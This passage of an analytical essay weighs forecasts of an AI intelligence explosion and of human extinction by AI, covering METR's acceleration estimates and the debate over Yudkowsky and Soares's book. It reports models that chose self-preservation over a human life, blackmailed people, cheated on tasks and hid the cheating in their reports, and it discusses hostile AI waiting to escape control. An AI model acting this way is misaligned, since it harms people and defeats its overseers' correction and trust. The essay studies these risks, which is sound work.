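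They then used the grade to revise the forecast dates of the explosion. The scenario came out 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. At 90% of the predicted pace, the simple division gives a takeoff from about March 2027 to the spring of 2028.

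This procedure applies the same correction to the explosion as to revenue and test scores. It assumes that the loop will work as the scenario describes and that only the dates were wrong. None of the grades for revenue, valuation or computing tested that assumption.

### Why the early steps separate the rivals so little

Someone who expects steady progress without an explosion would also have predicted better coding agents, higher revenue and larger data centres in 2025, and needn't have expected lower benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that people can agree about where the scores are heading but still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

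Suppose all fifteen predictions had come true, and each success was 1.1 times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it was not. If the successes were independent, the full set would be about four times as likely if an explosion was coming (1.1¹⁵). But the seven computing predictions largely overlap, and revenue tends to rise with capability. If the fifteen contained only three independent pieces of evidence, the full set would be 1.3 times as likely (1.1³). By the same reasoning, a grade of 65% is mainly evidence against the original dates and only slight evidence against the explosion.

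The prediction about AI's boost to research came close to the key step, but it had the worst data. After the scenario appeared, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that its authors had not known of this result and had set the starting value for the boost too high. One of them added, in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, that the prediction's score of 17%, the lowest grade, was so low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the boost's size, rather than of how fast it was growing.

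Fitting curves to capability scores is a better test, because a loop above 1 should eventually make the scores rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared straight lines with steeper curves, including a hyperbolic one, by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But the acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single invention can cause a one-off acceleration without any help from AI, so this result also fits both forecasts.

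The rivals do disagree openly about the self-improvement loop. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls AI 2027 "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. People could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningfully", and settling the question requires measurements from inside the AI companies.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published more than most about how much AI contributes to its research. Its *When AI builds itself* describes the change from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But merging eight times as much code doesn't necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries.

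Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, puts the March figure at 1% and says people supervised only the general direction of the work Claude led. Anthropic made the measurement itself, using its own models as raters. It also said it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

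The share of work that Claude leads measures automation, which is only one part of the loop. A company could automate a quarter of its research and gain little if that quarter was the easy part. Even if it automated all of its research, each round of improvement could still take longer than the last.

Staff surveys come closer to measuring the effect on research but are less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on these risks and found that the company's survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

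### Two estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues used published figures to set the values in their condition. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set b to 6.5 based on the relation between computing power and Epoch's index. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

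To compare this with experience, they looked at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By 2026, staff at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold gain in their own productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% a point. The loop's strength is then about 0.6, as in the fading example. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think that the gain per point has been rising, so the average over those 16 points may understate what the latest models add. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

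The conclusion could change with different growth estimates. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9% they observed. If research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, the threshold rises again. They describe the calculation as very rough, and two of the nine economists work at METR, so it is not independent of METR's other findings. Every number in it is public, so anyone can redo it.

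The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is using the same scale as Cunningham and colleagues, he puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with their 0.6. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of research, each advance was costing more than the last, and there was no sign that progress was accelerating. Naam wrote that he might be wrong and that everyone needed better data.

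### An outside team looks inside

The last of Naam's reasons held for about two months. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that the pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though the true figure might be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

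They were confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that they were very uncertain about this figure. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

METR's estimate conflicts less with Anthropic's own finding of no sustained twofold acceleration than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Both numbers lie inside METR's interval. Some forecasters had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, for example, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards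 Potential RSI in 2027*.

If the pace is 2 and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8. If it stayed there, the loop's strength under the formula above would be 1 − 1/1.8, or about 0.44.

| METR's estimate of the pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Implied strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low) | 1.24 | 0.2 |
| 2 (central) | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 3 (high) | 2.6 | 0.6 |

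The low end is consistent with Naam and the high end with Cunningham and colleagues. The calculation uses test scores as a proxy for algorithmic efficiency and assumes the pace is now steady. If the pace is still rising, a loop above 1 also fits the data.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

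METR, an outside organization, has now examined the data, but other outsiders cannot see most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to develop AI faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers must therefore rely on METR's reputation as much as on its data.

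In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano, revised their dates after the two publications. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complained that they should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been reporting much the same thing. Forecasters can reasonably give an outside check more weight than a company's own claim, but the check gave them less reason to revise their dates if they already believed the company.

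### Telling the forecasts apart

Even a loop above 1 may not stay above 1. Suppose that training a model takes 20 hours, of which AI can speed up only ten. Making those ten hours ten times faster cuts the total to 11, and no further speedup can bring it below ten. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. METR tested six models on a program that people had already made 33 times faster, with a computing budget of up to $10,000. The models' contributions were small, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

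METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but had little confidence in this. Whether the acceleration continues will be more useful evidence. If the loop's strength is about a half, Anthropic's pace should level off near twice the old one while staff and computing keep growing as before. If the strength is above 1, the pace should keep rising past three times the old one.

Suppose the self-sustaining forecast gives a 70% chance that METR measures a pace of at least 3 in late 2027, and the levelling-off forecast gives 10%. Such a reading would favour the self-sustaining forecast by seven to one. But 3 is already within METR's range of uncertainty. If allowing for measurement error raised the 10% to 30%, the ratio would fall to 2.3 to one. More readings would help, but an explosion would leave little time to collect them. In the accelerating example above, an observer who needed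 three rounds to be sure would have less than 11 months left.

A company could learn more quickly from an experiment that gives some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same staff and computing, and compares how much each group improves the algorithms. If the two models were five index points apart, the teams with the newer model would get about twice as much done at the threshold of 15% a point (1.15⁵), and about 1.5 times as much at the estimated 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of this kind among the data they most need.

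## Human extinction by AI: the dispute over whether the forecast can be tested

If an intelligence explosion happened, people would share the world with AI systems far more capable than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predict in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone would then die. Some critics object that no observation made beforehand could show the prediction to be wrong. Others object that nobody has good grounds for putting a probability on it.

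### A forecast with conditions

"It" in the title means artificial superintelligence. The book's central sentence, quoted in full in segyges's *Counting arguments and AI*, covers any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The sympathetic *Book Review* stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares mean the deaths literally, and would change the forecast only by adding "probably".

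The forecast has no date, so decades without a superintelligence would not count against it. But because it gives survival such a low probability, a single outcome could almost refute it. If people built a superintelligence by present methods and were still alive twenty years later, that would favour a forecast of 90% survival over a forecast of 1% by ninety to one. Nobody can run this test safely, and if the forecast were right, there would be no survivors to record the result.

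The key step in the argument is predicting what a system far more capable than people would want and how it would act on that. Companies train AI models by gradient descent, which makes a vast number of small adjustments to the numbers inside a network, each meant to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favored ancestors who left descendants and produced people who like ice cream. They see a gap between what programmers intend and what training rewards, another between what training rewards and the motives that form inside the system, and a third between those motives and what the system does once it has more power. They expect the system's final preferences to be unpredictable and almost certainly at odds with ours, and they expect everyone to die as a side effect of its pursuit of them.

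Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI system goals that suit people (alignment), whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The dispute about testing is mostly about the third question, because anything people learn in time must come from weaker systems.

### Why weak systems may be poor test subjects

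In a passage quoted in Adler's review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (the review has the same title), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into "before" and "after". In the "before" period, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals. In the "after" period, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second, at the first attempt.

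This problem would be smaller if weak and strong systems behaved alike, as small and large bridges roughly do, but the two would face different choices. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply to critics of the book, points out that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by acting on them. S.K. adds that the best current models can probably tell when someone is testing them. Engineers who draw conclusions about strong systems from tests of weak ones have to judge the two comparable, much as volcanologists who pool eruptions have to judge the volcanoes exchangeable. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that judgement for AI.

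### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticized the book on this point in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask for a theory of training that makes checkable claims about existing systems, but agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of a hostile superintelligence. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

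They find very little of this kind in the book. The chapter on why AI systems would have alien motives contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two creatures watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real models. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither today's language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with both.

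Millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations the training data never covered, and rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since many motives, including a plot to poison everyone, could lead someone to share food.

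The cookie example works because people have often eaten their colleagues' baking without being poisoned. That experience is a reference class, and it makes poisoning improbable before anyone considers this particular colleague. People have no comparable experience of superintelligence. The example does show that suspicion needs a reason, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer their account of training as that reason.

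Barnett and colleagues criticise that account too. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they compare it to learning, as when a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest very probably comes to condemn it. One reader, commenting on a copy of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the rule for adjusting the connections is itself simple enough to fit into DNA. Engineers can adjust every connection in the network without necessarily knowing what to set it to.

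Researchers can test this part of the dispute by training small networks towards a goal and checking how often the networks pursue something else in new situations. The results would be relevant to the two analogies, even if they couldn't show what a superintelligence would do.

### Hard to check, easy to predict?

Defenders of the forecast first reply that being hard to check does not make a claim false. If nobody can test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, then the claim that it would and the claim that it wouldn't are both untestable, yet one of them must be true.

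A critic can answer that some theories are more open to refutation than others. Predicting that the sky will be green is riskier than predicting that it will be green or some other colour, which would be right whatever colour the sky turned out to be. But this is an objection to vagueness, and "everyone dies" is not vague. The objection applies better to the account of training, if that account would have been equally consistent with friendly and unfriendly chatbots.

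Another reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence when an argument shows that a future system would logically carry certain risks. That objection is fair if the premises are secure, but here they include empirical claims about what gradient descent does to a network.

The charge is a stronger objection to how confident the forecast is than to what it predicts. If the existing evidence barely favours either side, anyone who is 95% sure now must have been about 95% sure before seeing it. The theoretical argument alone then has to justify nearly all of that confidence, even though it relies on two disputed analogies and a key step that nobody has observed. A critic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand needs an equally strong argument that extinction is unlikely.

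Yudkowsky's own reply to the charge is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will still be intact after an hour is

2⁻⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

Similarly, a chess player cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, but can safely predict losing to it.

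These examples show that such forecasts exist, and that critics can't demand a timetable of every step. But physicists know the half-life because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, and chess players know how strong Stockfish is from its games. There is no such record for a superintelligence, and critics also ask why its dealings with people should resemble a contest that only one side can win. Many people who forecast an endpoint can also predict part of the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will be next month, and climate scientists who project the temperature in 2100 also project it for 2040. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to predict which company will build the first superintelligence, but their theory of how motives form should have consequences for the models that companies are training now.

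### Six cases from current models

They believe it does. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* contrasts an AI that truly wants to help with one whose stranger drives happen to make it helpful under normal conditions. Both would behave well in ordinary use, so only unusual situations can distinguish them. This is correct, because ordinary good behavior is equally likely from either AI, and it is a good answer to anyone who cites millions of pleasant conversations.

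For the unusual situations, they offer six pieces of evidence:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, made by the company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
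- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Some chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behaviour, and that it contrasts sharply with the view that AI systems are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues think every item on the same list fits a theory of human drives better, because blackmail, cheating and flattery are human vices and Hitler was a real person. S.K. disagrees and mentions stranger behaviour, such as a ChatGPT persona that was obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also points out that Grok's outburst did not have to be deliberately provoked. One apparent cause was an instruction not to avoid well-supported claims that were politically incorrect.

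The two sides are comparing different pairs of hypotheses. For example, blackmail in a staged test might have a probability of 10% if training reliably produces helpful systems, 50% if it produces systems that imitate human motives, and 50% if it produces systems with alien drives. Observing blackmail would then favour alien drives over reliable helpfulness by five to one, which is the comparison Yudkowsky and Soares make. Barnett and colleagues compare alien drives with human ones, and the observation would not favour either.

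Human drives would not make a superintelligence safe either. S.K. says that aligning such a system might be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would expect a high risk of disaster from a single superintelligent human. Barnett and colleagues are less worried. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, and so should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to people. S.K. answers that enhanced humans would keep most human instincts, and that none of them could destroy and rebuild a civilisation alone.

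The list is also weakened by how its cases were selected. They come from an enormous number of conversations and from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, so someone could have compiled such a list under almost any hypothesis. How often models misbehave is better evidence. Barnett and colleagues call the behaviour rare, which seems true of everyday chats. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that models quite commonly cheat on very difficult tasks when they work alone for long periods, and that they don't make the cheating clear in their reports. This evidence counts for more than good behaviour in everyday chats, because such tasks are closer to the work that companies want future systems to do.

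Cheating was also familiar long before anyone at MIRI wrote about it. Another comment on Barnett and colleagues' essay describes a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. The experiment shows that a system may learn something its designers did not want, but Barnett and colleagues also accept this and list it among the plausible risks of AI.

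The theory predicts odd and harmful behaviour from earlier systems in unusual conditions, and researchers have found some. The accusation that it predicts nothing about these systems is therefore too strong, though it is fair to object that less alarming theories make the same predictions. The six cases are a reason not to be complacent about current training, but they are much weaker evidence that applying the same training to a superintelligence would kill everyone.

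### What the stages in between could show

Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to shut down easily but far too weak to conquer the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through similar stages. People could observe problems during those stages and correct them, as they did with cars and aircraft. OpenAI's language models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company kept releasing models, finding faults and fixing them.

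Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy in which enslaved dragons, however slowly they grow, act together to burn their owners once they are mature. Because the dragons are imaginary, the analogy only restates the claim that owners can learn nothing from behaviour in captivity. The claim would hold if the dragons never misjudged their strength.

A hostile system in the middle of the range might well misjudge it. Suppose each of ten successive generations of AI would have a 20% chance of making a premature and visible attempt to escape control if it was hostile, and almost none if it was not. The probability that ten hostile generations would all stay quiet is

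0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

so ten quiet generations would favour the safer hypothesis by about nine to one. If hostile systems were careful enough to reduce the 20% to 2%, the probability of silence would be 0.82 and the ratio only 1.2 to one. The slow growth of AI is thus worth a great deal as a test if hostile systems make mistakes, and very little if they can wait. S.K.'s point that models recognise tests makes the lower figure more plausible. On the other hand, models that write out their reasoning at length have given researchers a place to look for such plans, at least while they remain poor at hiding them.

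Intermediate systems might also reduce the danger directly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that the worry about alien drives has "real force" but finds it less troubling for systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research and need not be given long-term goals that would be safe to pursue without limit. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, thought that three years of working with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. That is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, the length of this stage matters a great deal, though Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a detail. Even so, everything learned before the first system able to take over would come from systems that could not.

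### Three grounds for a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, but argue that nobody can justify a figure for extinction by AI well enough for a government to act on it. They know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic.

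A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases, as insurers do for car accidents. The choice of reference class might change an insurer's estimate by, say, 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build a superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

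A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Such neat cases are rare outside fiction, but Narayanan and Kapoor see one partial exception among threats to humanity.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid impact, even though it has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency falls as the energy rises. If each tenfold increase in energy made impacts five times rarer, an impact with a thousand times the energy would be 125 times rarer. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests. This estimate is less secure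 than the estimate of frequency, but anyone can examine the physics behind both.

| | Asteroid impact | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Thousands of smaller impacts | No agreed reference class |
| Theory | Mechanics, and the relation between energy and frequency | Guesses about the computing that a human-level system needs |
| Main unknown | The size that would end agriculture | Whether people could keep control |

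Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI system would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these estimates rely on shaky assumptions and don't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good record. But someone who has called many elections correctly would not persuade anyone that aliens are about to land, because the two subjects are too different. Extinction is just as remote from the questions on which forecasters have earned their records, and the wait for an answer is too long. Even millions of scored forecasts might not reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks.

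Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong. Forecasters of extinction by AI therefore have to guess that chance, as Ord and colleagues did for colliders, but they lack a good model to start from.

Astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody tries to prevent it, but a reader commenting on the essay argues that AI has no such baseline. The danger from AI comes from human choices, and companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product that people will buy. Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities only because they assumed different amounts of effort to prevent a catastrophe.

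### The estimate nobody states

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government cannot avoid the question by declining to write down a number. Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a catastrophe whose cost is L. The policy is worth adopting if the probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

p > C / (r × L)

If a policy costs a thousandth of the loss from extinction and would remove a tenth of the risk, it is worth adopting when the probability of extinction is above 1%. A government that weighs costs and benefits therefore acts as though the probability were below 1% if it rejects the policy and above 1% if it adopts it. Officials who say the probability is unknowable will still adopt or reject the policy, and nobody can criticise their estimate if they leave it unstated.

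Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their figures. They also warn that a catastrophe as large as extinction can make almost any sacrifice seem justified, even if its probability is tiny. The formula has this fault, since a large enough L brings the threshold close to zero. Governments need some protection against such arguments.

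But Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation also depends on an estimate. They want policies that suit a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. Someone sure that the risk was negligible would make much the same choices. One reader of the essay asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the danger. That is itself a forecast about extinction, and the reader doubted that they could be confident of it if such forecasts are so unreliable.

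Their criticism of published figures is still right. A number has no authority on its own, and a single percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. The 1% threshold is more useful to a minister because, although no one can determine the probability of extinction, it is somewhat easier to judge whether there is a good case that it exceeds 1%. People can disagree about that and still see which policies depend on the answer.

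### When the evidence fits both views

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) tries to prove that the disagreement will last. The essay calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would arrive at about the same value from the available evidence. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth is canonical because each new observation of its orbit narrows everyone's range of estimates. The essay claims that the chance of extinction by AI is not canonical, even for ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power.

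It treats a framework as a programming language. It gives each theory a prior probability that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories start out more probable. A theory that is short in one language may be long in another, so two reasoners who use different languages can start with very different priors. The length of a program that translates one language into the other limits how much those priors can differ.

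Suppose that every theory belongs to a high-risk group, which gives a 80% chance of catastrophe, or a low-risk group, which gives 1%. If w is the weight on the first group, a reasoner's overall probability is

P = 0.8w + 0.01(1 − w)

Suppose one reasoner starts at odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the high-risk group, four bits from even odds, and another starts at 16 to 1 against it. The table shows how far evidence for the low-risk group would bring them together.

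| Strength of evidence for low risk | First reasoner's probability | Second reasoner's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| 2 to 1 | 71% | 3% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2% | 1% |

The essay places the world's current situation near the top of this table. AI has caused no catastrophe so far, and both groups of theories predicted that equally well, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and, according to the essay, would stay there even after a thousand safe years.

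The mathematics shows that if the ratio stays near 1, the priors decide the result. The appendix defines this condition as the "evidential screening property", but the proofs don't show that AI has it. The crucial premise, that no current data distinguish between the views, is therefore an empirical assumption.

It is doubtful that the history of AI so far favours neither view. Both groups may well have given "no catastrophe so far" the same probability, but that is only a summary of the history. The full record also contains how models behaved, what researchers found inside them and how often attempts to correct them worked. Both sides treat this record as evidence. Barnett and colleagues count friendly chatbots against Yudkowsky and Soares, who count the six cases against the AI companies. Each side may exaggerate, but twelve independent observations that each favoured the same view by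 only 1.3 to 1 would together favour it by about 23 to 1 (1.3¹²), and the essay gives no reason to think that such observations don't exist. The thousand safe years would also be evidence against the high-risk theories if they included superintelligent systems that those theories had expected to kill everyone quickly.

The essay's second argument concerns how the catastrophe is defined. Some writers count any permanent loss of humanity's potential as a catastrophe. To confirm such a loss, an observer would have to know that humanity will never recover, and no program that examines a finite stretch of history can decide this in every case. This is an obstacle for forecasts that use that definition, but hardly for the book's forecast, because the death of every human being would happen by a definite date.

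The essay's most useful idea is that two people may revise their estimates of the danger in opposite directions after the same observation. In its example, a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone who expects capabilities to grow faster than our ability to control them sees more danger, while someone who expects warnings to bring regulation sees less. The essay names these positions after Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but says that it does not speak for either. Something similar happened in the dispute over Grok, where one side took the outburst as evidence of alien drives and the other as evidence of human ones.

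This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ratio stays near 1. If an observation moves two people strongly in opposite directions, at least one of them thinks it helps distinguish high risk from low risk. They can differ because "high risk" covers many theories, and people who weight those theories differently will disagree about how probable the observation was. The evidence is then informative to both of them but does not bring them closer to agreement.

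To estimate how long agreement would take, the essay models the gap between the two as a random walk. If a fraction f of observations widen the gap and the rest narrow it by the same amount d, a gap of size D closes after an average of

D / [d(1 − 2f)]

observations, provided that f is below a half. With a gap of eight bits and steps of a tenth of a bit, this takes 80 observations if all of them narrow the gap, 400 if 40% widen it and 4,000 if 49% do. Above a half, the two tend to drift apart and may never agree. These results depend on treating the steps as independent and f as constant, while real disputants can change their minds about what an observation means. The essay also cites a theorem by which people can disagree permanently after seeing the same endless evidence, but in the case it describes, each gives zero probability to the mechanism the other fears. Someone who gives that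 mechanism even 1% is not in this position.

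## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: judging the forecasters instead

When two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, we can compare how often each has been right about other things. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for human extinction. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the danger from AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and other causes. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics and no more than two years ahead. The rest were experts on the dangers.

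The tournament had four stages. In the first, participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. In the later stages they worked in teams, argued, revised their numbers and wrote up the best case for a higher and a lower figure. The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. It could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event, so on the long-run questions it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

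### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it give most of the medians here.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

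The median AI expert's odds of extinction by AI were about eight times the median superforecaster's. Evidence eight times as likely to appear if AI were going to cause extinction as if it were not would have brought the median superforecaster to the median expert's figure. Opinions differed even more within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

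The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about extinction is common. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas.

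The format of a question may also strongly affect the answers. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events for comparison. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was nearly six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between experts and superforecasters.

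Hardly any participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if participants, unlikely to be embarrassed by any result, were looking for confirmation of what they already thought rather than methodically weighing clues about the future. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

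There are more innocent explanations. Four months of discussion produced many arguments but few new observations, and careful people with different priors need not converge on arguments alone. Someone who believes the danger will come late will also make extreme forecasts only for the long run. The discussion itself was not very good. One participant recalled working with a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for comments on a forecast, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. The stalemate is therefore poor evidence that nothing could have persuaded either side.

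### The first 38 answers

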